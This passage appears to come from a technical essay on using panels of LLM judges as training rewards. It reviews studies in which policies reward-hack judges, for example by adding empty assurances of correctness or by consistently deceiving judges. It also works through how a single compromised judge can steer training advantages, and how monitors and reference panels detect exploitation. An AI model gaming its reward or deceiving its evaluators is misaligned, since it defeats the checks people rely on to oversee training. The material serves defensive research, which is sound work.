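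Kohli argues that the two studies disagree because they use different baselines. A panel easily beats its average member, since voting cancels some individual quirks, but it may not beat its best member. Kohli's own figures fit this: the nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, and the panel beat that average by 4.5 points but the best judge by almost nothing. The different baselines don't fully explain the disagreement, because Verga and colleagues' panel also beat its best member on two of the three question sets, though only by 0.014 and 0.004. That panel's members were close in quality, so the other votes did little to dilute the best judge's verdicts.

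A more recent test shows the same pattern. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had a small model write 32 answers to each of 120 math problems, then picked the answer to each problem that the judges scored highest. Answers chosen by a panel of five judges were correct 2.8 percentage points more often than those chosen by an average single judge and 2.5 points more often than those chosen by the best single judge, though the confidence interval for the second difference included zero. Neither estimate is precise because the small model solved few of the problems. But the panel clearly reduced how much the chosen answer's score overstated its quality, compared with either the average or the best single judge.

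Choosing a panel's members carefully can help. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and tried replacing one or two of them. In all eight combinations of dataset and panel size, they found a swap that raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and one measure of its diversity by 25% to 56%. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. These gains are probably somewhat inflated because they chose and scored the panels on the same items. Training adds another risk because weak judges can be easier to fool, as in the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues.

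Disagreement alone is poor evidence that a panel needs another member. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) keeps GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges partly because each pair disagreed on at least 11.1% of verdicts. Only a comparison with human labels could show whether the third judge improves the verdicts.

The best single judge is a fair baseline for accuracy, but a team needs human labels to find out which judge is best. It is a less suitable baseline for protection against tampering, because a team that relies on one judge gives an attacker a single target. A panel that only matches the best judge's accuracy may therefore still be worth its cost.

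### A panel as the training reward

The studies above use judges to grade or select finished responses. In training, the policy also adapts to the panel. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The judges had no detailed rubric. The reward came from the probability that a judge would answer "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?", so training required no reference answers.

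With the policy acting as its own sole judge, its accuracy at first rose from about 30% to more than 90%. In a much longer run, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and add empty assurances that the answer must be correct.

The researchers then averaged the scores of four judges: the policy itself and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the average score kept rising. The policy had found reasoning patterns that most of the judges accepted even when the answer was wrong.

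This experiment doesn't rule out using panels as rewards. All four judges were small, one was the policy itself, and they answered only a broad question about correctness. Stronger judges with specific criteria might take longer to exploit. But the policy still found errors that several developers' models shared, without help or access to the judges' weights.

Afrin and Shihab prove that a team can't detect an error all the judges share by watching for disagreement among them. Suppose five judges each give a response 0.8. Its true quality might be 0.8, with no error, or 0.4, with every judge 0.4 too generous. The scores are identical in both cases, and so is any statistic calculated from them. Telling the cases apart requires outside information, such as a human label or a known answer.

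By their formulas, if numerical scores had the same average correlation as Kohli's judges, and each judge's errors varied equally, averaging nine judges would leave 46% of a single judge's error variance, compared with 11% if the errors were independent. A team that monitored disagreement would miss that 46%. The other 54% would show up as disagreement, which mostly reveals the errors that averaging already removes. Training pushes the policy towards errors that survive averaging, so falling disagreement could mean that the responses are improving or that the policy has learned to exploit a weakness the judges share.

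Some shared errors are harmless in training. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that agreed closely with one another but were consistently stricter than expert panels. The researchers could detect this because they had 300 expert scores to compare against. If the judges were equally strict with every response to a prompt, the group-relative advantage would cancel the bias.

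In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts used the policy as the only judge, without the panel, and gave it the correct answer on a small share of the prompts. Accuracy stayed stable with answers on 10% of prompts and fell only slightly with answers on 1%. This suggests that a little outside information can help more than several extra judges. But open-ended tasks have no answer key, so a team would have to use human labels or judges that it keeps out of training.

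A separate judge is an imperfect substitute for the truth. Afrin and Shihab compared scores from two models of different families, both kept out of the panel. The scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where one model tended to give higher scores when the other gave lower ones. A team's estimate of the panel's error could therefore depend heavily on which model it picked as the standard.

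### Independent errors and independent compromise

The effective number of judges measures how often uncompromised judges make the same mistakes, not how easily one attacker could alter several of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 share many errors, but an employee who can change the weights of one can't normally change the other's. Conversely, two judges with unrelated errors could both run on a server that one intruder controls.

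For example, suppose each of nine judges has a 5% chance of being compromised during a training run, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is compromised is 37%, compared with 5% for a single judge. The chance that at least five are, enough to control a majority vote, is about 0.003%. Now suppose all nine replies pass through one service, which has a 1% chance of being compromised. An attacker who controls that service can change every verdict, so control of the majority becomes about 300 times as likely.

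Using judges from different model families helps most against an attack on one developer or one set of weights. The effect of a single altered judge depends on how the team combines the scores. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) shows that one corrupted judge can bias a plain average without limit, although capping each score would bound the bias.

Several kinds of access can cut across families:

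| What the judges share | Who could exploit it | What would make the judges more separate |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages in their training data | Someone who publishes text that several developers collect | Judges trained on different data, where developers disclose it |
| Training data written or labelled by another model | Someone who has altered that model | Judges that don't learn from one another's outputs |
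| The rubric | Its author or anyone who can edit it | A second rubric by a different author |
| The service that passes on requests | Its staff or an intruder | Direct connections to developers, or local copies |
| The code that combines the scores | The training team's engineers or an intruder | A separate recalculation from the original verdicts |

Web data is probably the hardest of these to use. Altered text alone rarely received top scores in *BadJudge*, and it would have to reach several developers and get through each one's filtering.

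Copying between models is harder for a customer to see. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Decider, a judge sold by the search company Perplexity. Perplexity built it from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, and the published training code uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to label some of the artificial examples. A panel of Decider, a Qwen model and an OpenAI model therefore has three brand names but not three separate origins. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't test whether a planted flaw could spread this way. Still, a team needs to ask what a judge was built from and which models or people labelled its training data.

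The rubric is the most direct shared weakness because one edit to it affects every judge. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, voting recovered little of the lost accuracy.

The service behind a model name can also change without the customer's knowledge. Rao and Callison-Burch reached DeepSeek's model through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to various companies that host models. The mix of hosts changed between two of their runs, eight days apart, although they requested the same model name. Li and colleagues recorded the model names they requested, but warn that a name doesn't prove which version answered.

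A rising effective number also doesn't show that a panel is safe. Hossain and colleagues simulated a group of judges failing together by reversing the correct labels on items where judges biased towards one answer position already favoured the other response. As they increased the share of reversed labels to 20%, the effective number calculated from the votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, making the panel appear more diverse while its decisions got worse. At 20%, only 79% of the verdicts backed by at least three quarters of the judges were correct.

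Several altered judges could have the same effect, since they would start to disagree with the unaltered ones. The team could more usefully track each judge separately on a fixed set of human-labelled responses and investigate any judge whose errors suddenly change. An attacker who knows the set could avoid altering verdicts on those responses, so the team would need to keep the set secret and regularly replace some of the responses.

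## Averages, vetoes and medians when one judge is compromised

A panel needs an aggregation rule, a formula that turns its scores into one reward. The mean weights every judge equally. The minimum takes the lowest score, so each judge has a veto. The median takes the middle score, however far away the others are.

Suppose two honest judges give a response 0.6 and 0.7. The median stays between those two scores whatever the third judge gives. If the code accepted a third score of 100, the mean would rise to 33.8.

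Statisticians compare rules by their breakdown point, the smallest share of the inputs that someone must control to move the result as far as they like. With three judges, controlling one is enough to do this to the mean, but the median requires two. The median tolerates one bad judge in three, two in five or four in nine.

When judges score several attributes separately, a team can use the geometric median, which is the set of scores with the smallest total distance to the judges' sets of scores. An algorithm starts from the mean, gives less weight to judges whose scores are further from the current estimate, recalculates the weighted mean, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. If each judge gives only one score per response, as with the rubric score R, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

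Unlike a separate median for each attribute, the geometric median considers each judge's scores together. If a judge gives 0 for one attribute and 5 for another when the others give about 2.5 for both, each mark is permitted, but the combination is far from everyone else's. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) uses this rule in a system where dishonest evaluators may give full marks to their partners' answers and zero to all others.

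### Three-judge panels with corrupted scores

Acharya and colleagues, at Amazon Web Services, tested these rules in June 2026. They collected scores from 13 open-weight judges with 4 to 675 billion parameters, formed panels of three, and replaced up to 50% of the individual scores with bad ones. They measured how far each panel's combined scores were from reference scores. In HelpSteer 2, one of their three datasets, people rated responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes.

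The error in the table is the root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes extra weight.

| Replacement scores | Geometric median compared with mean |
|---|---|
| All zeros, as when code can't read a judge's reply | Errors within 0.3 of each other |
| The mirror image of the correct scores | Errors within 0.3 of each other |
| Top or bottom marks at random for each attribute | Error of 1.18 against about 1.45 (HelpSteer 2, 30% corrupted) |
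| Wild numbers far outside the scale | Error of 9.2 against about 4,951 (HelpSteer 2, 40% corrupted) |
| The correct scores plus moderate random noise | Mean slightly better |
| None | Mean better by up to 6.4%, typically 0.9% |

The enormous gap comes from scores outside the range the rubric permits. Clipping every score to that range before combining them would remove it, and a training pipeline should do that anyway. The geometric median's error of 9.2 is also poor, because two sets of five marks between 0 and 4 can be at most 8.9 apart. With 40% of scores corrupted, at least two of the three judges are wrong on 35% of responses, and the geometric median is unreliable when most judges are wrong.

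This also helps explain the small differences in the first two rows. If two of three judges return all zeros, the geometric median is zero, while the mean keeps a third of the honest judge's scores. With 30% of scores corrupted, this happens on 22% of responses. Exactly one judge is wrong on 44% of responses, where the geometric median usually does better.

The result for random top and bottom marks is the most relevant to a working pipeline, since clipping wouldn't change those scores. A 19% smaller error for the same judging cost is worthwhile. But the experiment spreads bad scores at random over all three judges, whereas with a compromised judge they would all come from that judge and favour responses an attacker has chosen. The experiment also didn't include training a policy on the combined scores.

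### How a small shift becomes a full-strength update

On a scale from 0 to 1, one judge out of N can move the mean by at most 1/N, which is 0.33 in a panel of three and 0.11 in a panel of nine. This bound is misleadingly low in training, because dividing scores by their standard deviation magnifies small differences.

Suppose the policy writes eight responses. Two honest judges give every response 0.7, while a compromised judge gives two favoured responses 1 and the other six 0.4. In the table, the lead is a favoured response's reward minus the group's mean, before the division.

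| Aggregation rule | Reward, favoured | Reward, others | Lead, favoured | Advantage, favoured | Advantage, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised judge alone | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.450 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.150 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.225 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median, honest judges at 0.68 and 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.045 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

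Under both the mean and the minimum, training pushes the policy exactly as hard as if the compromised judge were the only judge. Adding honest judges wouldn't reduce that push under the mean here. With eight honest judges and one compromised judge, the rewards would differ by only 0.07, but the advantages would be the same.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, describe the same effect without an attacker. They trained models to recommend films, books and music, using several people's suggestions as the reward. When they averaged over 40 people, a title that one person suggested could get the same advantage as a title that all 40 suggested. One training run with averaged rewards went badly wrong after about 850 steps. Another, with controls on response length, trained normally, so they call the effect a worst case, though an attacker can aim for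 it deliberately.

The minimum blocks an attacker who only raises scores. If the compromised judge gave the favoured responses 1 and the other responses 0.7, the minimum would be 0.7 for all eight. It fails in the table because the judge also marks down the other responses, which lowers their minimum no matter how highly the other judges score them.

The median gives zero, which is the right answer when the honest judges see no difference. The last row shows how fragile this result is. One honest judge always gives 0.68 and the other always gives 0.74, so neither prefers any response. The compromised judge gives the highest score to a response it favours, which makes the median 0.74. It gives the lowest score to the others, which makes the median 0.68. It regains its full push because its score determines which honest judge's score is the median.

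A single criterion with 6% of the rubric's weight could produce such a gap if one judge always credited it and the other never did. Larger gaps are common. On a dataset scored from 1 to 5, Acharya and colleagues found that Claude models rated truthfulness 0.5 to 0.8 points below the reference scores, while several small models rated it too high by a similar amount. On a scale from 0 to 1, those offsets would be 0.13 to 0.20.

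### Repairing the median

One repair is to centre each judge's scores before taking the median, by subtracting that judge's mean for the prompt. The honest judges' scores of 0.68 and 0.74 all become 0. The compromised judge's mean is 0.55, so its scores become +0.45 for the favoured responses and −0.15 for the others. Two of the three centred scores for each response are 0, so the median is always 0 and all eight advantages are zero again.

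Centring helps only if it is followed by a median, because averaging centred scores gives the same advantages as averaging the original ones. *GDPO* (2026) describes a related method for training with several rewards, which normalises each reward within the group and then adds them up. In this example the honest judges would contribute nothing to the sum, leaving only the compromised judge's preference. This isn't a flaw in the method, which is meant to preserve distinctions between different rewards, but it means the method doesn't protect against a compromised judge.

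Real judges' scores also vary a little from response to response, and centring doesn't remove that variation. The compromised judge still makes the median the higher of the two honest scores for a favoured response and the lower one for any other. If the honest judges' scores vary independently around the same value, following a bell curve, the favoured responses get an average advantage of about 0.9, roughly half the full push. Making the variation smaller hardly helps, because the division scales it back up.

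A team can address this by skipping groups whose combined scores barely differ. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains that DAPO, a popular training method, already skips groups in which every response gets the same reward. A panel would need a threshold above zero. In the last row of the table, the median's standard deviation is 0.026, so a threshold of 0.05 would skip the group. The same threshold wouldn't skip it under the mean or the minimum, whose standard deviations are 0.087 and 0.130. The median needs only a low threshold because the attacker can move it only within the gap between the honest judges' scores.

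Skipping groups wastes responses that have already been generated and graded. On a large collection of mathematics problems marked right or wrong, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight already have no spread. Rubric scores are finer, so exact ties should be rarer, but a threshold would also discard some small but real differences. The loss may be tolerable, since near-tied groups tend to be the least informative even without an attacker. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in a normalised update has a lower limit that rises as the variance of the rewards falls.

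The team could instead stop dividing by the group's standard deviation, as the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO does. The push is then proportional to the lead in the table, so the 1/N bound limits it again. Compared with the compromised judge alone, the push is a third as strong under the mean, half as strong under the minimum and a tenth as strong under the median with unequal honest judges.

Evidence on how this division affects ordinary training is mixed. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing it improved both quality and diversity when rewards were noisy and close together. Li, Jiang and colleagues found that dividing by the standard deviation within each group helped their 2-billion-parameter model. They also tried dividing by the standard deviation across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps a near-tied group's advantages small as long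 as other groups have a wider spread.

None of these studies trained a policy with a compromised judge on the panel. I expect centring, the median and a threshold to work better together than any of them alone, but I base that on the arithmetic, not on an experiment.

### When honest judges can tell the responses apart

The examples so far favour the attacker, because the honest judges rate all the responses equally. Suppose instead that four of the eight responses are good and four are weak. Both honest judges give the good ones 0.9 and the weak ones 0.5. The compromised judge gives 1 to two of the weak responses and 0.4 to the other six.

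| Aggregation rule | Advantage, good (4) | Advantage, weak and favoured (2) | Advantage, other weak (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest judges only | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Mean | +0.76 | +0.15 | −1.68 |
| Minimum | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Median | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Median, honest judges 0.06 apart | +0.99 | −0.83 | −1.15 |

Under the mean, the favoured responses' advantage is 0.15, down from 1.73 in the earlier example. The attacker has still turned a clear penalty into a slight reward, but the good responses gain more. Under the median with unequal honest judges, the attacker can only reduce the penalty from −1.00 to −0.83, and centring would remove that effect.

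Taking the minimum score does worst. The compromised judge's 0.4 overrides the honest judges' 0.9 on every good response, so the favoured weak responses score highest and receive the full advantage of 1.73. Training then pushes the policy away from the good responses. A veto is a reasonable safeguard against one judge that is too generous, but it also lets one selectively harsh judge determine which responses score highest.

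An attacker therefore has the most influence when honest judges see little difference between responses, such as on easy prompts or late in training, when most responses may be good. The attacker is also effective at promoting a preference that the rubric ignores, such as favoring a brand name in otherwise equal answers.

### What the median costs in ordinary use

Afrin and Shihab compared the mean with five alternatives, including the minimum, in the mathematics experiment where judges picked one of 32 answers. None was clearly better or worse than the mean. The minimum picked a correct answer on 10.8% of the 120 test problems and the mean on 10.0%. They didn't test the median, and there were too few correct answers to settle small differences, but the results give no strong reason to prefer the mean even when every judge is honest.

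The choice between median and mean can still change individual scores considerably. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, uses the median of three judges. It compared the median with the mean on 168,383 sets of three scores. On the two parts of the rubric that need the most professional judgment, using the mean would have moved more than half of the scores by over 0.05.

The benchmark also excludes any judge from the same vendor as the model under test and averages the other two scores. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it would create a vulnerability in training. The median of two scores is their mean, so a panel of three that loses an honest judge also loses the median's protection against a compromised one. Someone could cause this by interrupting one judge's connection, without altering any judge. A training program should wait for the missing judge or call a spare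 instead of continuing with two.

Panels can also do worse than a single judge without any tampering. In *EvoLM* (2026), a policy trained with a single judge averaged 69.3% on a set of tests, against 66.2% to 67.7% for policies trained with combinations of five small judges. The researchers suspect that the judges used the scoring scale differently, which made the ranking of responses less clear. Centring each judge's scores would remove constant differences between judges, but not differences in how widely they spread their scores.

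### Using disagreement as a warning

*Judging the Judges* reports a similar problem in rubric-based training on medicine and science, where a plain average of several judges did no better than the best single judge. The combined judges outperformed each judge used alone when the researchers both gave more weight to judges that were more confident in their scores and dropped responses from the training update if the judges disagreed strongly about them.

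A compromised judge can exploit both changes. It can gain weight by reporting complete confidence. Leaving out disputed responses would stop the attack in the first example, since the compromised judge is equally far from the others on all eight responses. But a judge that gives absurd scores to every response with a safety warning could keep those responses out of training, however the honest judges score them.

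Automatic trust scores have a different weakness, because a loose threshold can let a compromised judge gain trust. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, simulated a network in which three of five small scoring models grade each answer. They lowered a model's weight when its score was more than half the scale away from the combined score, and raised it otherwise. Ordinary differences from the combined score averaged only 9% to 21% of the scale, so weights tended to rise to their maximum, and an attacker who stayed within the threshold would gain weight too. Under every attack, the results were almost identical to those of a plain mean.

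The median fared better in the same study. Before any attack, one of the five models tended to give better answers lower scores. The correlation between the panel's scores and a measure of answer quality was 0.58 under the mean and 0.75 under the median, about the same as for the best single model.

Disagreement between judges is probably more useful as a signal that a person should investigate. The simplest way to track it is to count how often the other judges outvote each one. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) reports these figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, which labelled 17,888 responses as harmful or safe. They split on 694, and each cast a similar share of the dissenting votes, with Llama casting slightly more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the majority 98.7% of the time, so the others outvoted it on about 230 responses.

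If someone altered that judge to reverse 0.5% of its verdicts, on responses where all three would otherwise agree, the count would rise by about 89. Chance would typically move the count by only about 15 in a sample of this size, so the change should stand out. Reversing 0.1% would add about 18 and could easily pass unnoticed. Counting each subject separately would help reveal the change if all 18 reversals concerned the same subject.

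For numerical scores, a team could record the signed difference between each judge's centred score and the median. The sign matters because random errors should roughly cancel out, while a judge that favours certain responses will keep deviating in the same direction on them. Counts will also drift as the policy changes, so the team should compare the judges over the same training steps. If a judge was compromised before the first step, the team will have no clean history to compare it with.

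### Compromised majorities and split panels

If an attacker controls two of three judges, the median is worse than the mean. Tian and colleagues simulated this by corrupting four of their five scoring models, so that any three included at least two corrupted ones. When the attackers lowered scores, the average payment for answers fell by 57.2% under the median and 52.1% under the mean. When they raised scores, it rose by 44.9% under the median and 39.3% under the mean. An honest model's score still influenced the mean but might not affect the median. Counting how often each judge is outvoted would also fail, because it would flag the honest one.

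One compromised judge can also move the median when the honest judges disagree. If they give a response 0.5 and 0.9, the compromised judge can set the median anywhere in between. Centring doesn't help, because the honest judges disagree about that particular response rather than differing by a constant offset. The gap may also be too large for a threshold to catch. The judges in *Office Comprehension Benchmark* disagreed often enough that a compromised third judge could have decided at least one verdict in nine.

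Moving from three judges to five reduces a compromised judge's influence. With one compromised judge and four honest ones, the median stays between the two middle honest scores. If the honest scores vary independently, that gap is on average about half as wide as the gap between the two honest scores on a three-judge panel. On a yes-or-no criterion, the compromised judge decides the result only when the honest judges split two against two. Honest judges that share many errors at least split less often, so the compromised judge decides fewer results.

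## A panel of judges kept out of training

When a panel of judges sets the reward, training pushes the policy to exploit whatever errors the judges share. A reference panel avoids this because it only scores the policy at intervals, while a judge that is cheaper to run supplies the reward. The team watches whether the two sets of scores diverge.

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested this arrangement in May 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science prompts, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model). Every 25 training steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the model's responses to the same 300 test prompts in each subject. The panel and the training judge used identical rubrics and instructions, so any difference in their scores came from the judges.

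### New credit that the panel rejects

Every judge makes some mistakes before training starts, so its overall error rate says little about what the policy is learning. Mahmoud and colleagues look only at new credit, meaning criteria that the training judge marks as met at one checkpoint but had marked as unmet at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel judges reject:

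exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three reject / weight of all new credits

Suppose the training judge newly credits four criteria with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. All three panel judges reject the criterion with a weight of 3, and two of them reject the one with a weight of 1. The exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. The criterion with a weight of 1 doesn't count because the panel split on it, which is why the researchers call their figures lower bounds.

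| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel's majority before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39% → 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In medicine, the rate also rose by about 25 points when the researchers used the weak judge to train policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

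These rates include ordinary noise. Suppose 60% of criteria are unmet, and the judge wrongly credits a random 5% of those at each checkpoint. Nearly 3% of all criteria would then gain a wrong credit between two checkpoints. If the policy has learned to meet another 3%, the exploitation rate is about 50%, even though the policy has exploited nothing. If the policy then learns to meet only 1% more between checkpoints, the rate rises to about 75%.

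A rising exploitation rate is therefore weak evidence by itself. The scores are stronger evidence, because under the weak judge the training reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off, and random errors at a constant rate wouldn't cause that. HealthBench, which the researchers ran with a separate grader (GPT-4.1), showed a similar split. The policy trained with the weak judge in medicine rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper's main text says a quarter). The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and had barely slipped by step 450.

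### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups. The ankle-sprain rubric from the first section can illustrate them:

- In 36.0% of cases, the response met only part of the criterion. It might advise rest when the criterion asks for rest and cold packs.
- In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the response only implied. It might describe alarming symptoms without ever saying to see a doctor.
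- In 29.4%, the response was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. It might discuss recovery without giving a likely recovery time.

Splitting compound criteria into separate ones should reduce errors of the first kind. The mix of error types barely changed during training, so a sudden, large rise in one type, or a cluster of errors around one subject, could give a team looking for tampering reason to examine the judge. Nobody has tested this, and the categories rely on explanations of each error from GPT-5.4, a member of the panel.

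The panel also makes mistakes. The researchers compared the judges with about 3,200 expert labels in each subject, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so it was about as accurate as the panel members meant to check it. In the runs that used this judge, the panel may have rejected some credit that was correct.

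This matters less for detecting a compromised judge, because the panel doesn't have to be more accurate than the training judge as long as whoever altered the training judge can't also alter the panel.

### A warning signal from the policy itself

Running three leading models as judges is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a signal that needs no judge. Their signal, the self-internalization gap, measures how far the policy's ordinary responses are from those it would write if it could see the rubric.

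At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable the policy considered each response, first with the rubric in view and then without it:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

A token is a word or part of a word. If the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 26% less probable without the rubric. As the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing it, the gap moves towards zero.

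Within each of the four runs, the gap and the panel's score had a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped improving midway through training, but nothing in the training judge's own score indicated that training should stop. The comparison is useful only if the responses written with the rubric don't also get worse. In medicine, the panel scored those responses between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout, while the policy's ordinary responses never scored above 0.38.

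An attacker who alters the judge can't directly falsify this signal, because it is computed without the judge. But if someone adds a rubric criterion that rewards naming a brand of bandage, the policy will name the brand when it sees the rubric. As it learns to name the brand without the rubric, the gap narrows and the attack looks like progress. The gap is also an average over every token of every response, so it might hardly change if an attack only trains the policy to add one short phrase.

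### When the shared rubric is at fault

The medical run with the strong judge looked healthy by most of these measures. The training judge and the panel gave similar scores, and the exploitation rate stayed low. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare the trained policy's responses with the original model's on 500 prompts. The three panel judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

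The judges without the rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded accuracy or avoiding faults. The policy's responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. On HealthBench prompts, where physicians' rubrics put 22.5% of the weight on accuracy and avoiding faults, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. The researchers note that this evidence is correlational because they didn't retrain the policy with rebalanced rubrics.

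The judges without the rubric were in effect using a short generic one, since their instructions told them to penalise padding and count false claims. No human ratings show which verdict was right. But using a second standard revealed a problem that three more judges using the first standard had missed.

Some teams already add such a check. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that a policy's improvement held up when its answers were regraded by two judges that were not given the training rubric. Those judges had reference answers, which many open-ended tasks lack.

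This check would work best against an altered rubric that makes responses visibly worse. A response that names a brand but is otherwise excellent could still get a high overall rating. To catch that, someone would have to check how the responses had changed as well as whether they had improved.

### When the reference judge is fooled too

Yang and colleagues used a single reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and saw its score peak near step 240 and then fall while the training judge's score kept rising. They point out that a reference judge can be too strict or too lenient and still reveal such a split. A constant bias shifts the judge's whole score curve up or down without changing its shape. This reasoning fails if the policy learns something that fools both judges.

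In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale trained Llama-3.1-8B with a small judge that reasons before it gives a score, and used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge. Both judges gave the model higher scores as training went on. The trained model also beat the baseline model about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that GPT-4.1 judged. The researchers then read 100 of its responses and found that it was consistently deceiving the judges instead of doing the tasks. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to target the deception didn't solve the problem.

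The two judges weren't independent, because the small one had learned from the reference judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained judges without that reasoning, policies trained with those judges exploited them in ways that the reference judge caught. This supports choosing reference judges unconnected to the training judge. The connection doesn't fully explain the failure, though, since GPT-4.1 had no part in the training and still preferred the deceptive responses. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B are both OpenAI models, and a panel from three developers might have done better.

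A judge from a different developer can still be easy to fool. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a very small policy on school mathematics with judges of similar size from three families. At the start of training, the judges accepted between 16% and 28% of the policy's wrong answers. Late in training, a Qwen judge accepted 47%, a Llama judge 76% and an OLMo judge 89%. Reference judges face less pressure because the policy doesn't train against them, but a team could still test candidates by training a policy against them before choosing a panel.

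### Finding a planted bias in the training logs

In their experiment with a deliberate bias, Wang and colleagues added a bonus of 0.5 to a response's score whenever a second judge found a chosen feature in it. They trained Qwen3-4B, used Qwen3.5-27B for both judges, and recorded the score with and without the bonus. This let them mark the start of exploitation as the step where the average bonus reached about 0.1 (about a fifth of responses were earning it) and the feature had become common among top-scoring responses.

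The policy exploited features sooner when they didn't conflict with good work. On medical prompts, early responses with a polite, reassuring close were about as likely to be good as those without one, and exploitation began at step 68. Self-praise was more common in poor responses, and exploitation began only at step 460. The size of the bonus mattered less. Reducing it from 0.5 to 0.3 in one setting delayed exploitation from step 91 to step 133. An attacker could therefore use a small bonus for something good responses often contain anyway.

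Wang and colleagues then tested whether detectors could find the exploitation without seeing the bonus or the original score. The detectors worked from logs of the prompts, responses, rubrics and, in most cases, total scores. The error in the table is the distance between the detector's estimated starting step and the range of plausible starting steps, summed over the runs in which it detected exploitation.

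| Detector | Runs detected | Total error, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built agent, two versions | 6 of 6 | 11 and 20 |
| General coding agents, four versions | 6 of 6 | 80 to 329 |
| Fixed monitor without scores | 3 of 6 | 172 |
| Fixed monitor with scores | 3 of 6 | 255 |

The fixed monitors read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and assessed each step separately. The purpose-built agent compared early responses with late ones, guessed what had changed, counted how often the change appeared in between, and narrowed down when it began. A polite closing line looks harmless in any single response, so the agent probably did better because it compared responses over time.

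These results are encouraging, but the test was easier than a real attack. Each bias rewarded one visible feature on every prompt, and the agent could search the log of a finished run. All six runs contained exploitation, so the test could not measure the false-alarm rate. The agent could also misidentify the cause even when it got the timing right. One version dated the start of self-praise on medical prompts to within a step but described it as a formatting template.

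An ordinary benchmark can miss the same damage. After training on instruction-following prompts, the policy that had learned self-praise scored 23.7 on IFBench, which tests instruction following, while a policy trained without the bonus scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge happened to favor some of the habits these policies learned.

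### Which alterations a panel would reveal

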